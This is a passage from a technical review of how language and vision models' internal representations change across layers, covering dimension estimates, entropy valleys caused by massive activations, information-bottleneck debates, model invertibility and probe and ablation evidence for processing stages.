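Cheng and colleagues place the first appearance of meaning at the peak, while Valeriani and colleagues place it in the valley that follows. Cheng and colleagues suggest that differences in method may explain some of the disagreement, since they trained classifiers on last-token vectors while Valeriani and colleagues compared the nearest neighbours of averaged ones. The two results may be compatible. Suppose that two directions in a layer represent sentiment and forty others represent unrelated details. A classifier can ignore the forty, but the distances between vectors depend mostly on them, so a sentence's nearest neighbours will often have a different sentiment. If later layers drop the details, sentiment will have more influence on which vectors are neighbours, though the classifier may do no better than before. In that case, a classifier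 could detect meaning at the peak, but meaning would dominate the distances only in the valley.

### Middle layers with very low entropy

Skean and colleagues found what looks like the opposite profile when they computed the matrix entropy of all the token vectors in a single prompt at each layer. In Pythia-410M, the entropy fell sharply in the middle layers and recovered towards the output. Among Pythia models with between 14 million and 1 billion parameters, the drop was greater in the larger ones. The drop also grew during training, while the earliest layers changed little after the initial phase. Entropy in the middle layers was even lower for prompts with many repeated tokens.

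More recent models show a similar profile. *Surfing the Activation Wave* (2026) reports that entropy in Qwen3-4B starts high, falls, then rises again to a peak at layer 28. In Llama-3.1-8B, it starts high, drops abruptly after the first layer and climbs to a maximum around layer 27.

Skean and colleagues attribute the valley to autoregressive training, in which a model predicts each token from the ones before it. BERT, which fills in masked words using the text on both sides, kept a high entropy throughout. Among five image transformers, only AIM, which predicts image patches in order, had a valley. However, Mamba, a language model that also predicts the next token but isn't a transformer, had a much flatter curve. This suggests that autoregressive training can't be the whole explanation and that something about transformers must contribute.

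### One enormous vector can collapse the count

The likely contributor is the massive activation, an activation thousands of times larger than typical, usually at the first token of a text. It sharply lowers global counts of dimensions. Ten directions, each with a variance of 1, have a participation ratio of 10. Adding an eleventh direction with a variance of 1,000 reduces the ratio to 1,010² / 1,000,010, or about 1.02, even though the original ten directions vary as much as before. The matrix entropy falls from 2.3 to about 0.08.

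Queipo-de-Llano, Arroyo and colleagues (2025), in *Attention Sinks and Compression Valleys in LLMs*, proved that one direction must dominate a language model's token vectors when the first token's vector is long enough. If M is the squared length of that vector and R is the sum of the squared lengths of all the others, the strongest direction accounts for at least M/(M + R) of the total squared length, and for more if the other vectors point partly the same way. When M is far larger than R, the remaining directions account for little of the total, whatever the other tokens represent. In the middle layers of Pythia-410M, the upper limit this sets on the entropy almost exactly matched the entropy they measured.

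The researchers also tested whether the massive activation causes the valley in entropy. In Llama-3-8B, the first layer's MLP block produces this activation. When they removed what the block adds to the first token and left everything else in place, the entropy stayed between 0.4 and 0.5 instead of falling to 0.02. Some models build up the massive activation in several steps, and removing only one step made the valley shallower without eliminating it.

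The same intervention removed attention sinks, which are attention heads that direct most of their attention to the first token. They copy almost nothing from that token, so they have little effect on the residual stream. In the intact Llama, 85% to 100% of heads in the affected layers were sinks, and after the intervention none were.

On this basis, Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues propose that language models mix, compress and then refine information. In roughly the first 20% of the layers, attention spreads widely, so each token's vector takes in information from many other tokens. Then the massive activation appears, the entropy drops, and the sinks largely stop the mixing until about 85% of the depth. In the remaining layers, the vectors of ordinary tokens grow to a length comparable to that of the first token's vector, the entropy recovers, and attention concentrates on specific positions,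 such as the previous token.

This account has an advantage over many others because a single event marks the start of the middle stage, and it happens at the same layer in a given model whatever the prompt (layer 5 in Pythia-410M). But the entropy has to fall when the first vector grows, so those two curves count as only one piece of evidence. The link with attention sinks is a separate but weaker finding, with an average correlation of 0.58, compared with −0.9 for the entropy.

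The percentages are also approximate. In some models mixing happens only in the first layer, and the middle stage ends gradually, since the ordinary vectors begin to grow at 40–60% of the depth. The researchers used the logit lens to read answers to multiple-choice questions from intermediate layers, and accuracy started rising sharply at about the same depth, well inside the supposed compression stage. They noticed this but did not make it a separate stage, because the massive activation does not change there.

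### How a peak and a valley can occupy the same layers

The study that found a peak and the study that explained the valley both include Llama-3-8B and Pythia-6.9B. In both models, the peak begins about 20% of the way through the network and is mostly over by about 60%, so nearly all of it falls in the stage that Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues call compression.

The studies did not measure the same sets of vectors:

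| Study | What each point is | Measure | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Valeriani and colleagues | Average over one sequence's tokens | TwoNN (local) | Early peak, then a low region |
| Cheng and colleagues | Last token of one text | Gride (local) | Early or middle peak |
| Skean and colleagues | One token of a single prompt | Matrix entropy (global) | Middle valley in Pythia |
| Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues | One token of a single prompt | Matrix entropy (global) | Valley, caused by the first token |

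If a prompt has 100 tokens whose vectors all have length 1 and are perpendicular to one another, its matrix entropy is ln 100, about 4.6, which corresponds to 100 directions. If the first vector becomes 1,000 times longer, the entropy drops to about 0.0015, which corresponds to about one direction, although the other 99 vectors haven't changed. A researcher who collects only the last token of each of 10,000 different prompts never includes the enlarged first vector, and so could find that the last tokens vary in more directions than before.

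The choice between a local and a global measure would matter even for the same set of points. Adding the same huge vector to every point leaves the distances between points unchanged, so the TwoNN and Gride estimates don't change. But the matrix entropy of the raw vectors falls almost to zero.

So the peak can describe how texts differ from one another, while the valley describes how much one token outweighs the others in its text. This reading is an inference from the methods, but the intervention on Llama supports it, because removing the massive activation was enough to remove the valley. A simple, direct check would be to compute the matrix entropy without the first token, and Gride on the last tokens, at every layer of the same model.

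"Compression" is therefore misleading if it suggests that the model has condensed the content of the text. Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues argue that compression helps, because linear classifiers work best at 25–75% of the depth, where the entropy is low. But this shows only that low entropy and the best classifier performance occur at the same depth, and the classifiers might do equally well there without the massive activation. The plateau in ESM-2 is better evidence of condensed content, since one large shared vector affects TwoNN much less.

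### An estimated rise is not a rise in true dimension

Schulte and Rügamer (2026) raise a more basic objection to the peaks themselves in *Rethinking Intrinsic Dimension Estimation in Neural Representations*. They point out that nearly all the components of a neural network are Lipschitz, which means there is a fixed limit to how much they can stretch the distance between two inputs. Such functions can't raise the dimension of a set, just as bending and stretching a thread can't turn it into a sheet. The true intrinsic dimension must therefore stay the same or fall from each layer to the next, so the estimates that rise through the early layers of image classifiers and language models must be rising for some other reason.

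Researchers had long known that the estimators give values that are too low in high dimensions. Ansuini and colleagues trusted their estimates up to about 20 and treated anything higher, including the whole top of their peak, as a lower bound. They described the error as moderate, but Schulte and Rügamer found that it grows drastically with the true dimension. The estimate also rises where the true dimension cannot, so the error varies between layers and can distort comparisons between them. Schulte and Rügamer obtained the same early rise when they estimated the dimension for one image category at a time, and when they applied Gride to 10,000 Wikipedia prompts in Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral-7B and Pythia-6.9B.

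The bias comes from the limited number of samples. Halving the typical distance between neighbours in d dimensions takes 2^d times as many points, which is about a thousand times as many in 10 dimensions and about 10^30 times as many in 100. Dimension is defined in the limit as distances shrink to zero, but 500 photographs are too few to reveal the fine structure of a 100-dimensional set. For language models, the true dimension is zero at every layer, because there are only finitely many possible passages of 20 tokens and a finite set of points has dimension zero.

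The appendix of *How Deep Neural Networks Learn Compositional Data* (2023) explains how the estimated number of dimensions can rise when the true number falls. Suppose the inputs vary in many ways, but one of them, say brightness, varies far more than the rest. In a limited sample, the points seem to lie along a line, so the estimate is close to 1. A layer that removes the differences in brightness removes a dimension, but the estimate rises because the other dimensions become visible. In the paper's artificial task, the estimates for convolutional networks fell steadily with depth, without an early peak.

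The objection changes what the peaks mean, but sampling error alone wouldn't explain why the peak grows during training and disappears for shuffled text. At the distances that separate real inputs, the vectors spread out in more directions in some layers than in others, and the next layer receives vectors spaced that far apart. It is safer to read the estimates as a measure of this spread than as the dimension of an underlying surface.

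Even on that reading, we can't tell from a peak what the layers are doing. The brightness example shows that a layer can raise the estimate by discarding information. It could also compute new combinations of features, which is how Valeriani and colleagues interpret the early expansion, or weight existing features more equally. Probes can help separate these possibilities. In language models, they suggest that surface detail is lost at the peak and that grammar and meaning become easier to read. Probes can't show that the model needs the extra dimensions, but Cheng and colleagues suggest two experiments that could. One is to remove layers inside and outside the peak, and the other is to limit the number of dimensions a layer can use while the model processes text.

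## Is information lost between layers, or only made easier to use?

Cheng and colleagues found a peak in dimension in language models, and small classifiers became worse there at recovering which words a passage contained. The layers may have discarded this information, or they may have rearranged the vectors so that a small classifier could no longer find it. The three-step account requires rearrangement, because re-coding is supposed to change the format of information. A network that only filtered its input would instead remove a little more information at every layer.

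### What the data-processing inequality rules out

Entropy measures uncertainty in bits. Someone guessing which of eight equally likely images went into a network faces 3 bits of uncertainty, or three yes-or-no questions. Mutual information is the amount by which knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. For an input X and a layer's activations T, it is

I(X;T) = H(X) − H(X|T)

where H(X) is the entropy of the input and H(X|T) is the entropy that remains for someone who knows T. If T shows only whether the image is one of the four that contain an animal, 2 bits remain, so the mutual information is 1 bit.

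In a feedforward network, each layer computes its activations from those of the layer before. Anything one could work out from the second layer, one could also work out from the first, by computing the second layer's activations along the way. It follows that

H(X) ≥ I(X;T₁) ≥ I(X;T₂) ≥ … ≥ I(X;T_k)

By the data-processing inequality, a re-coding stage can't add information about the input or the correct answer, because it works only from the previous layer's output. In a transformer, the inequality applies to the vectors at all positions taken together, so a single position can still gain information through attention. For example, the last token's vector starts out with information about that token alone, and attention can add information about earlier tokens.

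Mutual information is also of limited use here because it stays the same under any reversible transformation. If a middle layer translated every vector into a different code without merging any two inputs, the mutual information would not change. It can therefore reveal a loss of information, but not the re-coding that the three-step account describes.

### The information bottleneck and its two phases

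*Opening the black box of Deep Neural Networks via Information* (Schwartz-Ziv and Tishby, 2017) uses mutual information to track what each layer keeps during training. It starts from information bottleneck theory, in which the ideal representation T keeps as little as possible about the input X while still predicting the label Y. This representation minimizes I(X;T) − β·I(T;Y), where a larger β gives more weight to prediction.

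Their networks were small enough to examine exhaustively. Each input was 12 binary digits, so there were 4,096 possible inputs, and the layers narrowed from 12 neurons to 2. The neurons used tanh, a function that maps any number into the range from −1 to 1. To estimate mutual information, the researchers divided this range into 30 equal bins and treated activations in the same bin as identical. They repeated the experiment with 50 sets of random starting weights.

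For the first few hundred epochs, or passes through the training data, the layers gained information about the label. Over the next several thousand, they slowly lost information about the input. Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby called this second phase compression and attributed it to stochastic gradient descent, the usual training method, which updates the weights using small random batches of examples. Once the error is low, differences between the batches outweigh the average direction of the updates, and the weights drift randomly. They believed this compression was largely why deep networks can avoid overfitting.

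Fitting and compression are phases of training, whereas encoding, re-coding and decoding are supposed to be stages at different depths of a trained network. A network could go through both phases without having any stages, because in these experiments the same layer first fits and then compresses. For every layer, the paper calls the mapping from the input to that layer the "encoder" and the mapping from that layer to the output the "decoder". Kriegeskorte and Douglas describe the same usage, in which the names depend on where the researcher divides the network.

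### How the choice of bins can produce compression

Saxe, Bansal and colleagues (2019), in *On the information bottleneck theory of deep learning*, reproduced the two phases using the original code. When they replaced tanh with ReLU, the compression phase disappeared, and the estimated information about the input only increased. They found the same contrast when they used a different method to estimate information in larger networks that classify handwritten digits.

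A single neuron can show why the activation function matters. Suppose a neuron receives one of four equally likely inputs (−2, −1, 1 or 2), multiplies it by a nonzero weight and applies tanh. The four outputs always differ, so the output contains the full 2 bits about the input. The table shows the estimates a researcher would get with wide and narrow bins, and with wide bins for a ReLU neuron.

| Weight | Outputs with tanh | tanh, bins of 0.5 | tanh, bins of 0.001 | ReLU, bins of 0.5 |
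|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | −0.20, −0.10, 0.10, 0.20 | 1 bit | 2 bits | 0 bits |
| 0.4 | −0.66, −0.38, 0.38, 0.66 | 2 bits | 2 bits | 0.8 bits |
| 3 | −1.00, −0.995, 0.995, 1.00 | 1 bit | 2 bits | 1.5 bits |

If the weight grows during training, measurements with wide bins show a fitting phase and then a compression phase, even though the tanh neuron never loses any information. At the largest weight, tanh pushes the outputs so close to −1 and 1 that they occupy only two bins. ReLU outputs have no upper limit, so they keep spreading into new bins as the weight grows. ReLU loses some information because it turns both negative inputs into 0, but this loss is the same at every weight.

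The problem is worse with continuous inputs, because the true mutual information in a network without noise is generally infinite. A real number has unlimited digits, so even a narrow layer can preserve details of the input in the later digits. To get a finite value, researchers have to add noise or bins that are not part of the network, and the result depends on how much noise or how many bins they add.

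*Estimating Information Flow in Deep Neural Networks* (Goldfeld, van den Berg and colleagues, 2018) confirmed this for the original tanh network. With 4,096 equally likely inputs, the true information is 12 bits in every layer throughout training, for essentially any weights. As the bins shrank, the estimates approached 12 bits and the compression phase disappeared.

### What is left of the compression claim

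Schwartz-Ziv and Tishby anticipated part of this objection. In a section on "the crucial role of noise", they acknowledge that mutual information is insensitive to the complexity of a deterministic function, and they propose adding a small amount of noise to fix this. Bonnasse-Gahot and Nadal (2025) also assume noisy neurons in *Category learning in deep neural networks*, and they point out that dropout, a common training technique, adds noise to real networks.

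Goldfeld and colleagues tested the idea by building noise into the network, so that mutual information was finite and reflected how the network operated. They found compression in a tanh network with a little noise on every hidden neuron. The information in the fifth layer rose until epoch 28 and began to fall around epoch 80, when inputs from the same category started to form tight clusters. Once the distances between vectors in a cluster are small compared with the noise, nobody can tell which input produced which vector. Information also fell in a small example they constructed with leaky ReLU, a variant of ReLU that does not flatten out in either direction. So Saxe and colleagues were right that the original measurements depended on tanh and binning, but flattening isn't the only possible cause of compression.

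On this view, the binned estimates were measuring clustering. Clustering is a real change in a layer's geometry, and it is relevant to stages because it varies with depth. In a four-layer network for handwritten digits, the two convolutional layers did little to separate same-digit pairs of images from different-digit pairs, while the two fully connected layers separated them clearly after one epoch. However, this boundary is also where the designers chose to change the layer type, as in AlexNet and VGG11.

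The proposed link between compression and generalization has held up less well. Saxe and colleagues found that linear networks could generalize well without compressing, while tanh networks trained on 30% of the data compressed but still overfitted. The tanh networks compressed just as much when Saxe and colleagues removed the randomness from training by using all the examples in every update. When Goldfeld and colleagues constrained the weights to prevent tight clusters from forming, compression almost disappeared, but accuracy on new examples was 98%, compared with 97% without the constraint.

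A narrower version of the claim still holds. Saxe and colleagues trained a linear network on a task with 30 relevant inputs and 70 irrelevant ones. The network's information about the irrelevant inputs eventually fell while it was still fitting the relevant ones, although its total information about the input didn't fall. (As elsewhere in their linear analysis, they assumed some noise to get finite values.) Bonnasse-Gahot and Nadal support the other half of the theory by showing mathematically that minimizing the usual loss for classifiers means maximizing the mutual information between the categories and the activations just before the output layer. That requires a network to keep information about the categories, but not to discard other information.

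### Can one recover the input from a deep layer?

Another way to look for loss is to try to reconstruct the input. *Depth and Representation in Vision Models* (Badger, 2022) starts with random pixels and adjusts them until a chosen layer of the image classifier ResNet-50 responds almost as it did to a photograph of a Dalmatian. Early layers yield a near-perfect copy, while the last two groups of layers yield a dog-like image with a different pattern of spots.

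The deep layers were not too narrow to hold the photograph. One of them had over 369,000 outputs, against about 268,000 numbers in the input. Instead, very different images produced almost the same activations. In untrained networks, the layer's response to a poor reconstruction was closer to its response to the original than its response to a slightly noisy copy of the original was. Training made the reconstructions from early layers clearer but not those from late ones. At any realistic precision, then, a deep image classifier does lose detail, and part of the loss comes from its architecture. (Neuroscientists have found a comparable loss of information about luminosity along visual cortex.)

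Language models seem to be different. *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* (Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues, 2025) proves that decoder-only transformers, the usual architecture of language models, are almost surely injective, meaning that two different prompts produce different final vectors at the last token. For any two prompts, the distance between these vectors is a real-analytic function of the model's weights. Real-analyticity is a strong form of smoothness, and such a function is either zero everywhere or zero only on a set of weights so thin that random starting weights have zero probability of landing on it. The researchers ruled out the first case by constructing one choice of weights that gives the two prompts different vectors. They also proved that gradient descent does not move the weights onto the thin set.

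The theorem assumes a finite vocabulary, a limited prompt length, starting weights drawn from a continuous distribution and a finite number of training steps. It also requires smooth components, so it doesn't cover ReLU models such as OPT. Its guarantee fails if a developer deliberately gives two tokens the same embedding.

The theorem also applies to exact real numbers, whereas computers round them. The last-token vector in Llama-3.1-8B has 4,096 components, so at 16 bits each it can take at most 2^65,536 values. With a vocabulary of about 128,000 tokens, prompts longer than about 3,900 tokens outnumber those values, so some prompts must share a vector. Such collisions may never matter in practice. Nikolaou and colleagues found none when they compared about 5 billion pairs of prompts in each of six models, or among 343 billion pairs built to be especially similar.

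An injective model can still hold information in a form that no part of the model can use. In the first layer of Llama-3.1-8B, the vectors for the closest pair of prompts were only 0.001 apart. They are distinct, but a later layer would need very large weights for the difference to affect its output. In the last layer the smallest distance was 0.62, but this doesn't show that the prompts became easier to tell apart, because the vectors also tend to grow longer with depth.

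Nikolaou and colleagues recovered prompts exactly with an algorithm called SIPIT. The vector at the first position depends only on the first token, so the algorithm runs the model on candidate tokens until one produces a matching vector, then repeats this for each later position. It recovered all 100 test prompts of 20 tokens from GPT-2 Small, taking about 28 seconds each on average. But it needs the vectors at every position and a copy of the model to run repeatedly. The researchers leave efficient recovery from the last vector alone to future work, although their theorem is mainly about that vector. *Language Model Memory and Memory Models for Language* (2026) similarly distinguishes strict mathematical invertibility from being able to find an inversion function in practice.

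### Usable information can rise from layer to layer

*A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints* (Xu et al., 2020) makes precise the distinction between having information and being able to use it. An opponent's encrypted messages have high mutual information with the opponent's plans, since the plans determine their content, but the messages are useless to someone who can't break the encryption. A measure of usable information therefore has to account for what the reader can compute.

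Let V be the set of predictors that a reader can use. The usable information that a layer T provides about a property Y is

I_V(T→Y) = H_V(Y) − H_V(Y|T)

Here H_V(Y|T) is the lowest average prediction error that any predictor in V achieves when it sees T, and H_V(Y) is the lowest that any achieves without T. The error for each case is −log₂ of the probability the predictor gave the correct answer, so the result is in bits. If V contains every possible function, usable information equals mutual information. Otherwise, processing can increase usable information, and *Mecha-nudges for Machines* (2026) gives decryption as an example.

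Usable information can rise from one layer to the next while total information falls. Suppose a layer contains two independent numbers, a and b, each equally likely to be 1 or −1, and Y is whether they are equal. The mutual information between the layer and Y is 1 bit, but the information usable by a linear probe is 0 bits, because neither number helps on its own and no weighted sum of them separates the two cases. If the next layer replaces the two numbers with their product, a linear probe can read Y directly, and usable information rises to 1 bit. Information about the input falls from 2 bits to 1, because neither number can be recovered from the product.

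A re-coding stage would have to do this, which gives the three-step account a testable claim. The choice of reader affects the result, much as bin size does, but the researcher at least has to state it. A set of bins is itself a limited reader, because it can't distinguish values in the same bin. For many purposes a linear probe is a more natural choice, because the next layer also starts by taking weighted sums of the activations, although it then applies nonlinear functions that a linear probe lacks.

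### Does BERT repeat the steps of a language pipeline?

Before neural networks became standard, text-analysis software often ran as a fixed sequence of programs, each using the output of the one before. In *BERT Rediscovers the Classical NLP Pipeline*, Tenney, Das and Pavlick (2019) claimed that BERT's layers follow much the same order. They used probes to locate different kinds of linguistic information. Parts of speech came first, then grammatical structure, the names of people and places, who did what to whom, and finally coreference (whether two expressions refer to the same thing).

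The word "pipeline" suggests that each step has to finish before the next begins, and the results don't support this. The order holds on average, but when Tenney and colleagues followed individual sentences through the layers, BERT often settled an ambiguous word late or revised an early decision using information from higher layers. Niu, Lu and Penn challenged the claim in a 2022 paper that turned its title into a question, *Does BERT Rediscover a Classical NLP Pipeline?*

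An average order can also arise without a sequence of linguistic operations. A word's part of speech often depends on its neighbours, while a pronoun may refer to a name several sentences earlier. If combining information from distant words takes more layers, coreference will become readable later even if the network has no separate coreference stage. One could test this by comparing the tasks on examples where the relevant words are equally far apart.

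Tikhomirova and Wulff (2026) probed many more models and properties in *Where meaning lives*. They studied 58 properties of words, most based on people's ratings or responses in experiments, in five encoder models, including BERT, and five decoder models, including Qwen3-32B. At each layer, they trained linear probes to predict each property's values from the vectors for individual words. They then subtracted the score of probes trained on shuffled values, to discount what a probe can achieve when the vectors and values are unrelated.

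Properties of usage, such as how common a word is, were easiest to read in earlier layers than properties such as how pleasant or concrete it is. When the researchers ranked the properties by depth, the rankings correlated above 0.30 for every pair of models and above 0.70 for some pairs of the same type. These correlations are far from perfect, but they are good evidence for a shared order across models that differ in size, training and architecture.

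The location of the peaks was less stable. Tikhomirova and Wulff obtained each word's vector in three ways: from the word alone, from the question "What is the meaning of the word …?", and from an average over 50 ordinary sentences. The choice of method changed the profile across layers about as much as switching to another model. Vectors from isolated words gave later and more pronounced peaks. When the word was given in context, the scores stayed within 80–90% of their maximum across much of the network, so the best layer was often only slightly better than many others.

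The final layer was never the best one for any property in any model. In the decoder models, fewer than 1% of the peaks fell in the last fifth of the layers. If injectivity holds in these models, the late vectors still identify the text, so the decline shows only that a linear probe has more difficulty reading the property, not that the network has discarded it. The decline fits a decoding stage that converts meaning into a format suited to predicting tokens, but it would also fit a network that kept the same code and added more and more unrelated signals to it.

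### What a peak in probe accuracy can show

A peak in probe accuracy shows that a property was easiest for that probe to read at that depth, on that set of examples. With proper controls, it also shows that the probe found a real relationship in the activations. The same standard applies to the word-sense probe of Lad and colleagues, which is part of the evidence for stages in language models.

A peak in probe accuracy doesn't show where the network computed the property. In the example with a and b, a linear probe would detect the answer only after the multiplication, even though the previous layer contained everything needed to determine it. The computation may also be spread over many layers, each making the property slightly easier to read. The peak would then fall where other changes begin to outweigh these gains. Low accuracy before or after the peak doesn't show that the information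 is absent, either. A more powerful probe could test that, but it might compute the property itself instead of finding it in the layer.

Even a property that is easy to read with a probe can affect different outputs in opposite ways. In *How Do Deep Networks Encode and Selectively Use Information?*, Shu (2026) changed the background texture of photographs and measured how this altered an image transformer's preference between pairs of categories. He then weakened the response of a group of 384 units to the new background by 10%. Within the same run of the network, this made the background matter more for one pair of categories and less for another. A second group of units had the opposite effects. The changes were all below 0.001 on the scale of the category scores, so they are weak evidence of how much the background affects the network's final choice. But they show that whether a group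 of units strengthens or weakens the background's influence depends on the output, which a probe trained on the layer alone would miss.

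## What evidence suggests separate stages in language models?

Probes alone can't establish separate stages, so researchers also need to change the network and record what goes wrong. In *The Remarkable Robustness of LLMs*, Lad, Lee and colleagues (2024) deleted and swapped layers in a range of language models. They combined the results with probes, attention patterns and counts of neurons to argue that the models work in four stages. Part of their aim was to reconcile iterative refinement with the many reports of specialized attention heads and neurons.

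The June 2025 version of the paper covers 16 models from five families (GPT-2, Pythia, Phi, Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3.2). They have 12 to 48 layers and 124 million to 6.9 billion parameters, which is small by current standards. Most experiments used a million tokens from the Pile, a large public collection of text.

### Deleting and swapping layers

To delete a layer, Lad and colleagues set everything it adds to the residual stream to zero. To swap two neighbours, they ran layer 11, say, before layer 10. They then compared the altered model with the original in two ways. One was agreement, the share of positions at which both models rank the same token first. The other was the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which compares the full set of probabilities P from the original model with the set Q from the altered one:

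KL(P‖Q) = sum over all tokens of P · log₂(P/Q)

The divergence is 0 when the two sets are identical. Suppose the original model gives two tokens probabilities of 60% and 40%, and the altered model gives them 90% and 10%. Both models rank the same token first, which counts as agreement, but the divergence is about 0.45 bits.

Models with a layer deleted or two layers swapped agreed with the original's top prediction 72–95% of the time, without any retraining. That range must describe layers away from the start, because deleting or swapping the first layer ruined every model's predictions. The damaged models spread their probability over a great many tokens rather than getting stuck on one. Swapping the last two layers had a similar effect in some models, although the GPT-2 models kept most of their predictions. Deleting a middle layer did little damage, and swapping two did even less.

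"Robust" is relative here. If each token independently had a 72% chance of matching the original, a run of 20 tokens would match in full about once in 700 attempts. At 95%, it would match about one time in three.

Deleting a layer can also have a small effect even when that layer contributes a lot. In *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2025) found that adjacent layers systematically counteract each other's contributions to the residual stream in five of the seven open models they examined. Suppose layer 10 adds 5 along some direction and layer 11 subtracts 4 in response. If someone deletes layer 10, layer 11 may have nothing to correct, and the stream ends up only 1 lower along that direction than it would have been.

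The damage curve by itself separates the two ends of a network from its middle. To get four stages, Lad and colleagues had to add other measurements. Their stages can be matched to the three-step account as follows:

| Stage | Rough depth | Proposed job | Step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detokenization | First few layers | Combine neighbouring tokens into words and names | Encode |
| Feature engineering | Up to about the midpoint | Build features, such as the sense of a word | Re-code |
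| Prediction ensembling | Midpoint to about 90% | Turn features into candidate next tokens | Decode |
| Residual sharpening | Last 10% or so | Suppress leftovers and settle the probabilities | Decode |

On this layout, decoding takes up about half of the network, much more than "late layers" suggests. The abstract of the final version, *Remarkable Robustness of LLMs* (2025), calls its proposal for interpreting models a "hypothesis" instead of a "framework" and renames the last stage residual calibration.

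### Joining the pieces of words

A tokenizer may split a long word such as "circumnavigate" into several tokens, which the model can treat as a unit only after attention has combined them. If early layers combine them, they should attend mostly to nearby tokens.

Lad and colleagues measured how much each token attends to the 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16 tokens before it. Heads in the early layers focused strongly on nearby tokens, and attention gradually became less local in deeper layers. This fits the idea of a detokenization stage, but the decline is too gradual to show where that stage ends.

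They also looked for "subjoiner heads", attention heads that gather the pieces of a word, which Javier Ferrando and Elena Voita had described earlier. They tested sequences of 16 tokens, half of which ended in a single four-token word, such as "refurbishments" or "shenanigans". In one head in layer 2 of Pythia 2.8B, the final piece of the word attended most to the first piece, a pattern absent from the other sequences. This shows where the head attends. To find out whether the model depends on the head, one could ablate it and check whether the model still treats the pieces as one word.

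The June 2025 text also concludes from the damage at the first layer that this layer is an extension of the embedding and "only a function of the current token". This can't be literally true of a standard transformer, because attention in the first layer reads the embeddings of earlier tokens. In some of the models that Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues studied, the first layer is the only one that mixes tokens broadly. The description does hold for the embedding step and for the first MLP block in Pythia, which runs in parallel with attention and so reads each vector before attention has added anything to it.

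The mistake affects what can be concluded from the damage. Deleting the first layer removes some mixing between tokens, but it also removes whatever converts raw embeddings into the format later layers need. In a model like Llama-3-8B, it would also remove the massive activation, since the first MLP block produces it. A model could therefore fail without its first layer even if that layer assembled no words.

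Elhage, Voita, Gurnee and their colleagues found neurons in early layers that respond to specific tokens, words and short phrases. These findings are better evidence for detokenization because none of them depends on deleting a layer.

### Word meaning becomes readable before the prediction does

The main new evidence for a feature engineering stage comes from probing for word sense. Lad and colleagues used the Word-in-Context task, which is to tell whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. For example, "bank" has different meanings in "the river bank" and "the robbed bank". They trained a linear probe on the word's vector at each layer. The probes' accuracy rose through the early layers, peaked near the middle and then fell.

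This pattern appeared in all the model families, but the probes were not very accurate. Their plotted accuracies were roughly 50% to 65% on a yes-or-no question where guessing would be right about half the time. The location of the peak is also somewhat uncertain, because the peaks that Tikhomirova and Wulff found depended heavily on how they obtained each word's vector. Lad and colleagues also cite work by others, including studies that changed a model's factual answers by editing MLP blocks in the middle layers, and probes that detected sentiment and truth in those layers.

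To test whether the model was already using these features to predict the next token, they then applied the logit lens at every layer and computed the entropy of the resulting prediction. Entropy is 0 when all the probability is on one token and about 15.6 bits when it is spread evenly over 50,000 tokens. It stayed high through the early and middle layers, so the probe could read something about word meaning in layers where the logit lens showed no clear prediction.

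The June 2025 text adds that the KL divergence between these intermediate predictions and the final one was "low" at the same depths. That looks like a slip for "high". A low divergence would mean that the early layers already predicted almost what the whole model predicts, and the paper itself goes on to describe the divergence as falling steadily from about the midpoint. (This divergence compares a layer with the end of the same model, whereas the one in the deletion experiments compares an altered model with the original.)

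High entropy in a middle layer's logit lens output is still ambiguous, because the logit lens can read a prediction only if the layer represents it in the format that the unembedding decodes. The layer may not have computed the prediction yet, or it may already represent it in another format. Both explanations are compatible with a later decoding stage.

### Neurons that promote tokens and neurons that suppress them

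From about the midpoint of the network, the entropy of the logit-lens prediction falls and the prediction approaches the final one. Lad and colleagues looked for the neurons responsible. The output weights of a neuron in an MLP block set the direction in which it pushes the residual stream when active. Multiplying these weights by the unembedding matrix gives the neuron's effect on the score of every token in the vocabulary.

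For a typical neuron, these effects form a hump around zero. Some neurons have almost no effect on most tokens and a strong effect on a few. If the strong effects are mostly positive, the researchers call the neuron a prediction neuron, because it promotes particular tokens. If they are mostly negative, they call it a suppression neuron. The effects of both kinds have distributions with high kurtosis (unusually heavy tails) but opposite skew.

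Prediction neurons began to appear around the midpoint and were densest at about 85% of the depth. KL divergence fell most steeply where their numbers were rising. The share of prediction neurons varied greatly between model families. In the best-performing Phi models, nearly 15% of the neurons in a layer were prediction neurons and 25% were suppression neurons, which is five to eight times the density in GPT-2.

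Counting prediction neurons requires only the weights, so the choice of text can't affect the result, but the count doesn't show how often those neurons fire. It is also less independent of the logit lens than it seems, because both methods use the unembedding matrix. If only a model's later layers write in the output's format, the logit-lens prediction will improve and prediction neurons will appear at the same depth. The two findings together are then a single piece of evidence for a change of format, which is still what the three-step account means by decoding.

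The term "ensembling" implies a stronger claim, that many such neurons jointly contribute to predicting the next token. To test this, Lad and colleagues gave GPT-2 XL passages of 24 tokens and trained linear probes to predict whether the final token ended in "-ing". The probes used the activations of 32 prediction and suppression neurons related to the suffix, taken at the preceding token. The best single neurons, which were suppression neurons, did about as well as the model's own predictions. Probes that combined several neurons did better than any single neuron, and sometimes better than the model.

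This result only weakly supports the existence of a special ensemble, because combining several partly reliable signals of any kind usually works better than relying on one. The probes also had an advantage over the model, because they learned to answer only this question, while the model has to predict exact tokens. Comparing the ensemble with equally large groups of neurons, either ordinary ones from the same layers or any from the middle of the network, would be more informative.

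In roughly the last 10% of layers, prediction neurons become less common, but the intermediate prediction keeps getting closer to the final one, in some models faster than before. Suppression neurons increase sharply and outnumber prediction neurons. In all 16 models, the MLP blocks also make their largest updates to the residual stream near the end. Lad and colleagues therefore propose a separate final stage that removes obsolete features and lowers the scores of improbable tokens.

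If late layers sharpen the prediction, running them twice should sharpen it further. The researchers repeated each layer in a block of five, so a block starting at layer 5 ran as 5-5-6-6-7-7-8-8-9-9. Repeating blocks in the second half of a model consistently gave its final prediction lower entropy than the unmodified model's. Repeating blocks at 80–90% of the depth also improved benchmark scores. But entropy fell for blocks throughout the second half, where prediction ensembling is also supposed to happen, so the experiment is stronger evidence of a difference between the two halves of the network than of a boundary between ensembling and sharpening.

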